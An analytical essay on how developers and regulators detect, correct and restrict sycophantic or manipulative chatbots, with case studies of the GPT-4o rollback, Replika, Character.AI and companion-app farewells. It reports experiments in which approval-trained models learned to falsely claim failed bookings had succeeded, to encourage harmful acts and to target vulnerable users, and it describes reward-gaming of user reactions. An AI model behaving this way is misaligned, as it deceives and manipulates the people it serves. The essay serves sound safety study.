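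Google DeepMind leaves less severe risks to Google's other safety practices, some of which include release thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had to meet "required launch thresholds" for child safety that expert teams had developed. The company could set similar thresholds for guilt trips, sycophancy and encouragement of emotional reliance. These would be easier to apply than the CCL, because testers can count such behaviour in a sample of conversations without predicting its effect on society.

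## How a finding leads to a design change

A bad test result rarely shows what caused it, so the developer has to find the cause, fix it and check that the fix worked. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the week of the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

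OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals. These signals measure things like whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape how the chatbot behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

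The updated model did more than flatter people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their ratings and habits with other users'. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI's research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, wasn't yet part of the process. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

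The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A *New York Times* investigation into the decision drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. It found that the new version won the A/B test because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. OpenAI, however, says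 nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

A better rubric might have helped if OpenAI's reviewers noticed a problem but couldn't name it, as the company says, but it would have made no difference if they named it correctly and management overruled them, as the *Times* reports.

### Where a trigger would have stopped it

Nothing required OpenAI to act on the testers' comments before deciding to launch. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress, so nobody had to act on a worrying result about the model's ordinary behaviour.

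A workable rule would require a named person to order a targeted test whenever a tester feels uneasy about a new version, and to hold the release until the results came in. Blocking the release on unease alone would probably be too strict, since somebody will dislike the tone of almost any new version. Testing for sycophancy takes little effort. The old and new versions could each respond to 400 messages in which someone describes a bad plan and hopes for praise. If the old version endorsed 10 per cent of the plans and the new one 20 per cent, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (z = 4.0).

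The A/B test couldn't have triggered the change, because people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its human testers. A sudden rise in approval without a matching rise in accuracy might even be a good reason to read some conversations before release.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems in areas such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and A/B test results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even minor updates and describe their known limitations.

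The sycophancy tests did appear in August, when OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported scores for the new models and for GPT-4o. Some later updates to ChatGPT also came with published tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers an October update on mental and emotional distress, but it came out on 27 October, more than three weeks after the update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* (2026) includes the company's first dedicated tests of how a model treats under-18s. OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use those, which is sensible given how much Gemini 3 Pro's attempts at persuasion varied with the setting.

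In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi saw no improvement in the model's results on mental health and self-harm. He objected that the tests only checked whether a reply broke OpenAI's policy, which a chatbot could follow while still talking someone into a bad decision.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its most important promise, which was to stop a launch over a bad score or a tester's objection. Publishing a score proves only that the company ran a test, and the GPT-5 card doesn't give a sycophancy score at which OpenAI would have held the model back.

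### Why approval can teach manipulation

About five months before the update, Williams and Carroll had used simulated users to show how training on approval can go wrong. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, those users rated its replies, and training made well-rated replies more likely.

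In one exercise, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model reported it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-style exercise, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

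In one version of the therapy exercise, only a vulnerable 2 per cent of users rewarded the model for encouraging them to do something harmful, and the model came to target them. Their background notes hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model could pick them out even when the notes didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished them from the other users.

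Williams and Carroll then tried to correct the problem by mixing in ordinary safety training, which made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. This had little effect on the behaviour in the therapy exercise, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the correction had worked.

They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking exercise it led to subtler manipulation. The model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The filter missed these questions because a considerate travel agent might ask them too. In the therapy exercise, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model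 learned to encourage harm by training on the borderline ones that remained.

The experiments used simulated users, and Williams and Carroll acknowledge that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. The GPT-4o update is probably the closest thing to a replication with real people, although OpenAI changed several things at once and can't be sure how much the ratings contributed.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) provides cleaner evidence that models exploit real users' reactions. It describes training a model partly to earn the "Love" reactions that people attach to messages. Messages that had earned them often contained phrases like "bye, sending love!", and the share of the model's replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent. Saying goodbye more often is hardly manipulative, but the model had learned to copy a sign of approval without becoming more useful.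 Giving the reactions less weight in training kept the share to 2.0 per cent and avoided the repetitive goodbyes.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small number of malicious ratings from ordinary users can lead a model to give false information to everyone. Limiting the weight of any one user's ratings might make such an attack harder.

### Correcting the training, the instructions or the memory

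If the reward causes the fault, the lasting fix is to change what training rewards. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less among paying users.

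*GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the worry that penalising obvious flattery will eventually teach models to flatter in ways people don't notice, though it accepts that the change is a large improvement for now. The booking exercise makes this worry reasonable, but OpenAI's figures can't confirm it or rule it out, because a score that misses subtle flattery would fall whether the flattery disappeared or became harder to see.

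Changing the system prompt is much quicker, which is why OpenAI did it first on that Sunday night. But OpenAI acknowledges that a system prompt influences replies less than further training does, so changing it works best as a temporary fix. It can be the right lasting fix when the instructions cause the problem. For example, if an operator has told its health chatbot to sell a programme by making people feel guilty, the operator should rewrite those instructions. Deleting only the list of tactics may not be enough, because in Google DeepMind's policy experiments, a model with a covert goal changed people's opinions almost as often without such a list as with one.

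Memory can make either kind of fault worse. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes increased the effects of sycophancy, though it had no evidence that this happened generally. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that knows someone's biases and emotional weaknesses could choose the appeals most likely to overcome their resistance, and could gradually change what they want. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, says that profiles that overemphasize comfort or agreement can lead a system to be selective in what it tells people. The person's response then feeds back into the profile.

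Suppose the man with the café has complained to his chatbot for months that nobody believes in him. The chatbot might use this memory to make its encouragement more persuasive, or to recognise when he doesn't want to hear about the rent. Deleting it would prevent both. A narrower correction would stop the chatbot from using his insecurities to persuade him, but still let it consider them in order to be careful with him. Whichever the developer chooses, it should test the model with realistic memories, because a fault that affects only one kind of user may never show up in an account with no memories.

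### Correcting what happens at goodbye

Companion apps show how much harm a single point in the interface can do. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and two colleagues had GPT-4o play the user and say goodbye 200 times in each of six apps. Flourish, a mental-health app, produced no manipulative replies. In the other five, the share of manipulative replies ranged from 13.5 per cent in Chai to 59 per cent in PolyBuzz, with an average of 37.4 per cent.

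They then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes, chose a farewell message and received one of six replies. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar farewell from an imaginary app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it.

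| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra seconds | Likelihood of quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

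All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer, and enjoyment didn't explain why. The hint worked mainly by making people curious, while the others worked partly by making them angry enough to answer back. In a sample of people who wrote again after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the hint's power to manipulate, because a neutral farewell closes the conversation, while most people would answer "I want to say one more thing" whoever wrote it. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect didn't depend on a long relationship.

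The last column suggests why complaints are a poor guide to what needs correcting. The hint kept people longest but made them no more inclined to quit. A company that looked only at cancellations would remove the pleas and the arm-grabbing but keep the hint. When the researchers asked people directly, they rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral reply, so a survey could reveal manipulation that doesn't show up in cancellations.

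The fix is to let a goodbye end the conversation. The company can delete the reply if it is scripted, but if the model learned it in training, the company will probably have to retrain the model, because blocking particular phrases may just lead to new wording. General chatbots can develop similar behavior. TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business* reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 in March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". If that is right, ChatGPT was still using one kind of engagement hook almost a year after the rollback.

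### The same test before and after

A corrected system should be retested with the same prompts, settings and reviewers that revealed the fault. The farewell audit would be easy to repeat, but a corrected app that gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes could still have a true rate of manipulative replies as high as about 1.5 per cent. At a million goodbyes a day, that would mean 15,000 manipulative replies daily.

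Retesting only the conversations that went wrong can make a useless correction look successful. Suppose a chatbot flatters people in half its replies to a certain kind of message. The developer collects 100 flattering replies and gives the same messages to the unchanged chatbot again. About 50 of the new replies will contain no flattery, so the problem will seem to have halved. To avoid this mistake, the developer must rerun both the old and new versions and compare the results.

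Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides a useful example of a correction. Researchers sampled a million conversations and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The researchers concentrated on relationships, where 25 per cent of conversations were sycophantic. This subject had the largest number of sycophantic conversations, and users also argued with Claude more often about it. Across all subjects, sycophancy appeared in 18 per cent of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9 per cent of the others.

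Anthropic therefore invented relationship scenarios based on the ways users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them by the company's written principles rather than by users' approval.

To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a demanding test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and it also improved on other subjects. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were clingy. An earlier model changed its answer under pressure, but Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't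 clingy and pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had described.

The test used only conversations that had already gone wrong, so it doesn't show that sycophancy in everyday relationship conversations fell from 25 to 12.5 per cent. Anthropic also changed many other things between the two models and doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement. To find out whether it did, Anthropic could have trained two otherwise identical models, one with the relationship scenarios and one without.

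### New cases and other judges

A model can learn to pass a familiar test while keeping the underlying fault, so some test cases should be new. Anthropic trained on invented scenarios and tested on real conversations, which is better than using the same cases for both. In a note in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI identifies which alignment tests it wrote after training and warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

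New test cases should include people like the 2 per cent of users whom Williams and Carroll's model learned to target. Since a random sample would contain very few of them, the developer could test several hundred such profiles and report those results separately.

Claude models graded both the training replies and the conversations in Anthropic's study, so a form of flattery that they all miss could persist through training and go undetected in the evaluation. Anthropic's researchers checked a small subset of the grades by hand, but a stronger check would have people rate a larger sample of replies without knowing which model wrote them.

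### Effects on people and new faults

OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures count sycophantic replies and don't measure whether users made better decisions after the correction. Google DeepMind found in experiments that counts of manipulative cues poorly predict influence. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and suggests interviewing people after they receive advice.

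Developers already have most of what they need for a better test. They could randomly give some users the old version and others the corrected one, then ask both groups a week or a month later what they did and whether they would do it again. This suits milder faults, because it would be unethical to keep people on a version that the developer knows is dangerous. Even a month may be too short for some decisions, such as leasing a café, where regret can take longer to appear.

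Return visits would be a bad measure of success here. Users returned more often to the sycophantic GPT-4o, according to the *Times* investigation, and someone who has become dependent on a chatbot will return every day. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help reduce advice that people soon regret but may do little about dependence.

A correction can also go too far. A chatbot that criticises every plan is no more honest than one that praises them all, so the test should include some good plans. It can also include harmless requests, to show whether the new version refuses too often. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users complained that it was "stiff and robotic", according to Surge AI, which sells human evaluation of AI models. Surge AI investigated with 490 paid evaluators and 850 conversations. It didn't tell the evaluators which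 model they were talking to, which is a good way to separate real coldness from annoyance at losing a familiar product.

Some new faults may be unrelated to tone. The main GPT-5 model was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o but did significantly worse on tests for threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, though OpenAI judged the failures in the latter to be of low severity. Reducing flattery evidently did not solve the related problem of emotional reliance, since the August version of GPT-5 still did badly on it before the October update, which clinicians helped to shape.

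### After the corrected version is released

Some faults will appear only in live use, so developers should release a corrected version to a small share of users first. OpenAI ran an A/B test like this on a ChatGPT update in April 2025, but measured approval and usage instead of sycophancy. Reviewers could have read a random sample of those conversations before OpenAI released the update to everyone. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a fault that lasted a few days could affect many of them.

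Developers should keep monitoring with the same measure that justified the correction. If a developer reports that sycophancy has fallen by 70 per cent, it should repeat the measurement after each later update and state how large an increase would require another correction. Otherwise, several small changes to memory, data and rewards could bring the behaviour back, much as similar changes first produced it.

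The developer also needs a safe version to return to. According to The Decoder, the version that OpenAI restored in April also had sycophancy problems. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company's leaders had received puzzling emails in March, a month before the update, from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. The rollback removed the new fault but returned these users to much the same chatbot they had written about.

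## When use is restricted or withdrawn

A redesign can take months, while people go on using the faulty version, and sometimes the redesign fails. The alternative is to limit who may use the system, for how long or for what. Mild limits inconvenience users so little that they need hardly any evidence, but severe limits need more because they take away something that many people value and some depend on.

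### From a reminder to a withdrawal

The mildest restriction is a reminder to take a break or that the companion isn't human. A suspicion that long sessions do harm is enough to justify one, since an unnecessary reminder wastes only a few seconds. But reminders can't do much about manipulation, because a user who knows that the companion is software may still feel guilty about leaving it. The rules in California and China also apply to continuous use, so someone who opens an app for ten minutes twenty times a day could spend 200 minutes on it without seeing a reminder.

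A hard time limit is justified only if there is evidence that the amount of use causes the harm. Otherwise, the developer should correct what the chatbot writes. There is little such evidence so far, because neither the four-week ChatGPT trial nor the experiment in which people gave up ChatGPT established that longer use causes more harm.

Turning off a feature makes sense when a comparison shows that the harm disappears without it and attempts to correct the harm have failed. Suppose the chatbot that encouraged the man with the café flatters him only when it can use months of memories, and retraining hasn't helped. The developer should then switch off memory until it finds a better fix.

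An age limit makes sense when a harm falls mostly on young people, or when nobody can safely test a service on them. Researchers can't ethically give a few hundred 14-year-olds an AI companion that may make them dependent, so a developer may never have good evidence that its redesign is safe for children.

A developer can also bar a system from discussing a subject. If an investment assistant kept pushing risky funds after two rounds of retraining, its developer would have good reason to stop it from recommending funds at all. But users then need somewhere better to take their questions. A man who asks about his sleeping tablets at two in the morning may have nowhere else to turn, so a redesign that directs him to a crisis line is better than simply refusing to answer.

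Suspending an operator is right when the operator's own instructions are manipulative. If a company has told its health chatbot to frighten people into buying a programme, retraining the model is a slow response. One confirmed instruction like this is strong evidence, because nobody writes it by accident. Suspending a user's account is suitable when that user is manipulating other people with a model, but it makes little sense as a way to protect someone the chatbot has been manipulating.

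Withdrawing the whole system requires a serious fault that affects users generally, or one that nobody can trace or contain. The decision also depends on what people would use instead. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days in April 2025 because it had an earlier version to restore. A small AI companion company with only one model doesn't have that option.

### Three restrictions

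Three companion and chatbot services have taken something away from their users since 2023, for quite different reasons.

| | Replika in Italy | Character.AI | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order or announcement | 2 February 2023 | 29 October 2025 | 29 January 2026 |
| Took effect | Promptly | By 25 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 |
| Who decided | Data protection authority | The company | The company |
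| Who lost access | Everyone in Italy | Under-18s, to open-ended chat | ChatGPT users |
| Reason given | Risks to minors, possible breaches of data law | Feedback from regulators, experts and parents | Low use, improved newer models |

### Italy and Replika

Replika, an app from the US company Luka, creates a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after press reports and its own preliminary checks. Its president then issued an urgent order barring Luka from processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka blocked the app and website there.

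The case was about data protection, especially for children. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Replika asked new users for their name, email address and gender, but not their age. It had no way to block users who made clear that they were minors, and it risked exposing them to unsuitable replies, including sexually explicit ones.

In June 2023 the Garante suspended the block on six conditions. Luka had to show users an updated privacy policy, put an age gate on every registration page, stop children from entering another date of birth after a refusal, and make it easy for people to exercise their data rights. It only had to submit plans for the other two, which were keeping minors out more reliably and letting users report inappropriate content. None of the six conditions dealt with whether the companion made adults dependent on it.

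Luka reported in July 2023 that it had met all six. By April 2025, the Garante had checked the system again and found that the age gate was still easy to get round. A child it turned away could try again in a private browser window with a different email address. A child who had lied about her age could later enter her real date of birth in her profile and keep her access, even though the company then held evidence that she was a minor. The app reacted to conversation about age only when users stated outright that they were under 18, and then it just asked them to confirm that they weren't. Users could report bad replies, but the investigators couldn't establish what happened to the reports.

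The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct the faults. Its press release *AI* (2025) also announced a €5 million fine and a new inquiry into how Luka had trained the model, and noted that an appeal was pending. In a separate case, the Court of Rome annulled one of the Garante's orders against OpenAI on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court did so on jurisdictional grounds, without examining the alleged infringements. Luka's appeal may raise a similar question about jurisdiction, because the company had told the Garante that its only establishment in the European Union was in the Netherlands.

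### Character.AI and under-18s

Character.AI, which lets people create characters and talk to them, announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with the characters. Teenagers could chat for two hours a day at first, and the limit would fall over the following weeks. They would still be able to make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says the ban applies from 25 November.

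Character.AI's stated reason for the ban does not mention the lawsuits against it. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the ban followed several suits accusing the company of endangering children. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) also mentions growing pressure from lawmakers.

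Character.AI had already introduced other safeguards, so the ban seems to have followed a redesign that didn't settle the matter. Outsiders can't easily tell whether those safeguards failed to protect children or only failed to satisfy critics. This matters for adults, who kept access to open-ended chat, because if the safeguards failed to protect children, a lonely 18-year-old is probably not much safer than she was at 17. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports questions about the age checks and about wider harms from chatbots.

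### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. Some had grown attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In its announcement of the final retirement, OpenAI (2026) describes the protest more mildly, explaining that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

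In the announcement, OpenAI cites better personality and creative support in its newer models, and says only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It gives no safety reason for the retirement. The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates the attachment to the model. Even 0.1 per cent of 100 million people is 100,000. If only subscribers could choose GPT-4o but the percentage counts all users, the share among subscribers was also higher. It would be 2 per cent if one user in 20 subscribed, for instance.

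The model also stayed available through OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products. This fits a decision to simplify ChatGPT better than a response to manipulation, because a sycophantic model is riskier in a companion app with hidden instructions and lonely customers than in ChatGPT. OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists GPT-5.1 as retired from ChatGPT less than a month later, which also suggests routine turnover of models.

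OpenAI says the protest helped shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and ChatGPT now has controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A developer that lets users make a model warmer should test whether it also becomes more sycophantic.

### Who found the problem

Only one of the reasons the three decision-makers gave, OpenAI's usage figure, came from a company's own data, and it measured popularity. Journalists drew attention to Replika before the regulator acted, and Luka introduced its age checks only after the regulator's order. Character.AI acted amid lawsuits and political pressure. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 is a better example of a company restricting a model over a fault it recognised itself, although it recognised the fault only after release.

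Companies may know more than they publish. A developer facing lawsuits has good reason not to announce that its own staff found children at risk, since plaintiffs could use the admission in court. Outsiders therefore can't assume that nobody at Character.AI had measured the problem.

Outside pressure tends to come late and to favour restrictions that outsiders can see. A ban on under-18s is easier to explain, and much easier to check, than a change in how a chatbot responds to a lonely 35-year-old, so a company under pressure may prefer the ban even where the change would protect more people.

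### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's duties to correct and withdraw a system apply mainly to high-risk systems. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think such a system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think using the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's health, within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone has died.

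These duties will have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Even then, they would not apply to the provider of a text-only companion app, however badly its users were harmed.

The Act treats the models behind the largest general chatbots separately. Since August 2025, developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, have had to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The reports must include possible corrective measures, but the reporting duty doesn't itself require developers to suspend anything. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. National authorities can also order the withdrawal of a system that breaks the Article 5 bans, if they can prove that it has caused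 significant harm or is likely to.

The AI Act would not have made Italy's action against Replika much easier. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, could already act urgently under data protection law, and a missing age check is far easier to prove than manipulation.

### California and the states that followed

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, relies on disclosure, reminders and crisis referrals. Operators may not let a chatbot talk to users unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. By default, it must also remind the minor to take a break at least every three hours, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. The governor signed the law on 13 October 2025, and anyone injured by a violation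 can sue, according to Plural Policy (2025). The law has applied since 1 January 2026.

The word "knows" in SB 243 weakens the law's protection of minors. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI laws target companion AI and mental health* points out that the law doesn't specify how an operator should find out a user's age. An operator that never asks may therefore have fewer duties than one that does.

An earlier version of the bill came closer to dealing with manipulation. According to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, it would have required operators to prevent engagement strategies that manipulate users emotionally and to undergo regular third-party audits. The enacted law has neither requirement. It also does not require operators to suspend a chatbot because of how it affects people.

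From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. These totals will be hard to interpret, because a doubling could mean that more users are in danger, that the company has more users overall, or that its classifier has a lower threshold. The totals also won't measure whether the referrals helped.

Eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, many of them broadly similar, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). Some require hourly reminders for minors, as MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) shows. Washington's law is the most relevant to manipulation because it restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. These include imitating a romantic partner and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going, according to IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*. The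 law would cover a chatbot's plea for gifts, which periodic reminders would not prevent.

Washington's and Oregon's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, and Idaho's and Nebraska's take effect on 1 July 2027, according to WashU Law.

### China's rules and the missing human

China has gone further than California. In April 2026, five agencies published rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The rules cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules exclude customer service, work assistants and educational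 tools that don't involve such interaction. It is less clear whether they apply when a student starts confiding in a homework chatbot, as Adam Raine allegedly did with ChatGPT.

Providers must not make users dependent by pleasing them excessively in ways that damage their real relationships. They also must not use psychological manipulation to lead people into unreasonable decisions that harm their legitimate interests. Like Article 5 of the EU AI Act, both bans require harm as well as manipulation, but unlike Article 5, they don't require the harm to be "significant".

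The rule on goodbyes applies even when no one is harmed. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. The farewell replies that researchers found in five of six popular companion apps would probably break this rule.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), proposed requiring a person to take over a conversation whenever a user explicitly raised carrying out suicide or self-harm, and the provider to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Article 13 of the final rules, available in Japanese translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), keeps the duty to contact someone but replaces the human takeover with a duty to intervene with necessary measures, such as offering help. It extends both duties to users who face or have suffered a serious financial loss.

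Dropping the takeover is understandable, since a takeover would require trained staff at all hours and most automated alarms are false. But a mistaken call to a user's father may do more damage than a stranger briefly joining the chat. Article 13 applies when the danger is clearly evident, and a careful provider would have a person check that it is before calling anyone.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft also proposed that providers limit or end the service for a user who presented a major safety risk, and report to the authorities. Article 24 of the final rules instead requires providers to act when the service itself presents a major risk, with measures such as limiting functions or suspending the service, and to keep records. This is an improvement, because cutting off a person in crisis may leave them worse off. However, the final rules drop the duty to report the case to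 the authorities.

The final rules are stricter for children than the draft, which would have allowed emotional companions with a guardian's consent. Providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to any minor, and they need a parent's or guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14.

The fines are small. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), even when a violation endangers someone's life or health and harm results. The authorities' power to suspend new registrations or shut down a service is a much greater threat to a large company. App stores must reject or remove apps that violate the rules. A provider must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

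### What a restriction costs

The people who rely most on a chatbot lose the most when it is withdrawn, and they may be the people the restriction is meant to protect. Character.AI gave teenagers 27 days' notice and lowered their time limit over that period. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users 15 days, and Replika's users in Italy had almost no notice. Withdrawing a chatbot gradually is easier on attached users but exposes them to its harms for longer. Four weeks seems reasonable if the danger is that users slowly become dependent, but far too long if the chatbot is encouraging self-harm.

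An age limit also takes the app away from teenagers it was helping. A shy 16-year-old who rehearses difficult conversations with a character loses access along with one who has stopped seeing her friends. A restriction based on signs of dependence would distinguish between them, but the company would have to monitor both much more closely.

Some users who lose access will move to another service. Suppose a companion app seriously harms 80 minors a month, and an age limit keeps out three quarters of them. The limit prevents 60 cases a month if those minors all stop using companion apps. If half of them switch to an app that is equally harmful, it prevents 30. If that app is twice as harmful, because nobody supervises it, the limit prevents none. A regulator can reduce this problem by applying the same rule to every app, as China does through app stores, but a single company can't.

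Age checks make mistakes about adults as well as children. Suppose an app has a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 18, and its software recognises 90 per cent of the minors but also flags 5 per cent of the adults. It flags 90,000 minors and misses 10,000. It also flags 45,000 adults, so a third of the people it flags are old enough to use the app.

Those 45,000 adults then have to prove their age to a company that may already know their most private thoughts. Character.AI planned to use its own software and the verification company Persona, with facial recognition and government identity documents if these weren't enough, according to TechBriefly's *Character AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025). A date-of-birth box avoids this loss of privacy, but Replika's case showed that it does little to keep minors out. Luka also proposed to treat payment for a "romantic" version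 as an extra age check, because customers would need a card. But a teenager can borrow a card, and the company would be earning money from the attachment that made the check necessary.

The stronger check seems justified for an open-ended romantic companion, despite its drawbacks. It would be hard to justify for a general chatbot that people mostly ask about homework and recipes, because limiting a few features for users who seem young would expose far fewer people to identity checks.

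### Whether restrictions work

The best evidence that some people benefit from losing a chatbot comes from the experiment in which ChatGPT users gave it up. But those users had agreed to stop, unlike a teenager who loses a companion chatbot against her will and can look for another right away.

The Garante's second check of Replika shows that a company can report full compliance while children can still get access to its service. It does not show how many children got access or what happened to them.

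Researchers could learn more by studying the effects of the restrictions. Character.AI's 17-year-olds lost open-ended chat while its 18-year-olds kept it, so a survey of both groups before and after the ban could have shown whether the younger ones slept more, saw friends more often or moved to another app. Italy's block allowed a similar comparison with countries where Replika stayed available. The American state laws take effect on different dates, which could allow another comparison, although companies may well introduce the same reminders everywhere at once.

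### When to lift a restriction

The conditions for lifting a restriction should be set when it starts. The developer has to know what caused the fault, correct it, and pass the same test that revealed it. If the restriction depends on an age check or a filter, somebody outside the company should also try to get round it. The Garante did this in its second check of Replika, but it should have done so before the app reopened. Two of its conditions for reopening required only plans.

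OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August 2025 because subscribers wanted it. That was a fair reason to reverse a product decision, but user demand isn't evidence that a model is safe. If OpenAI had removed the model for manipulating people, the same protests would have been a poor reason to restore it, since users' attachment to it was part of the problem.

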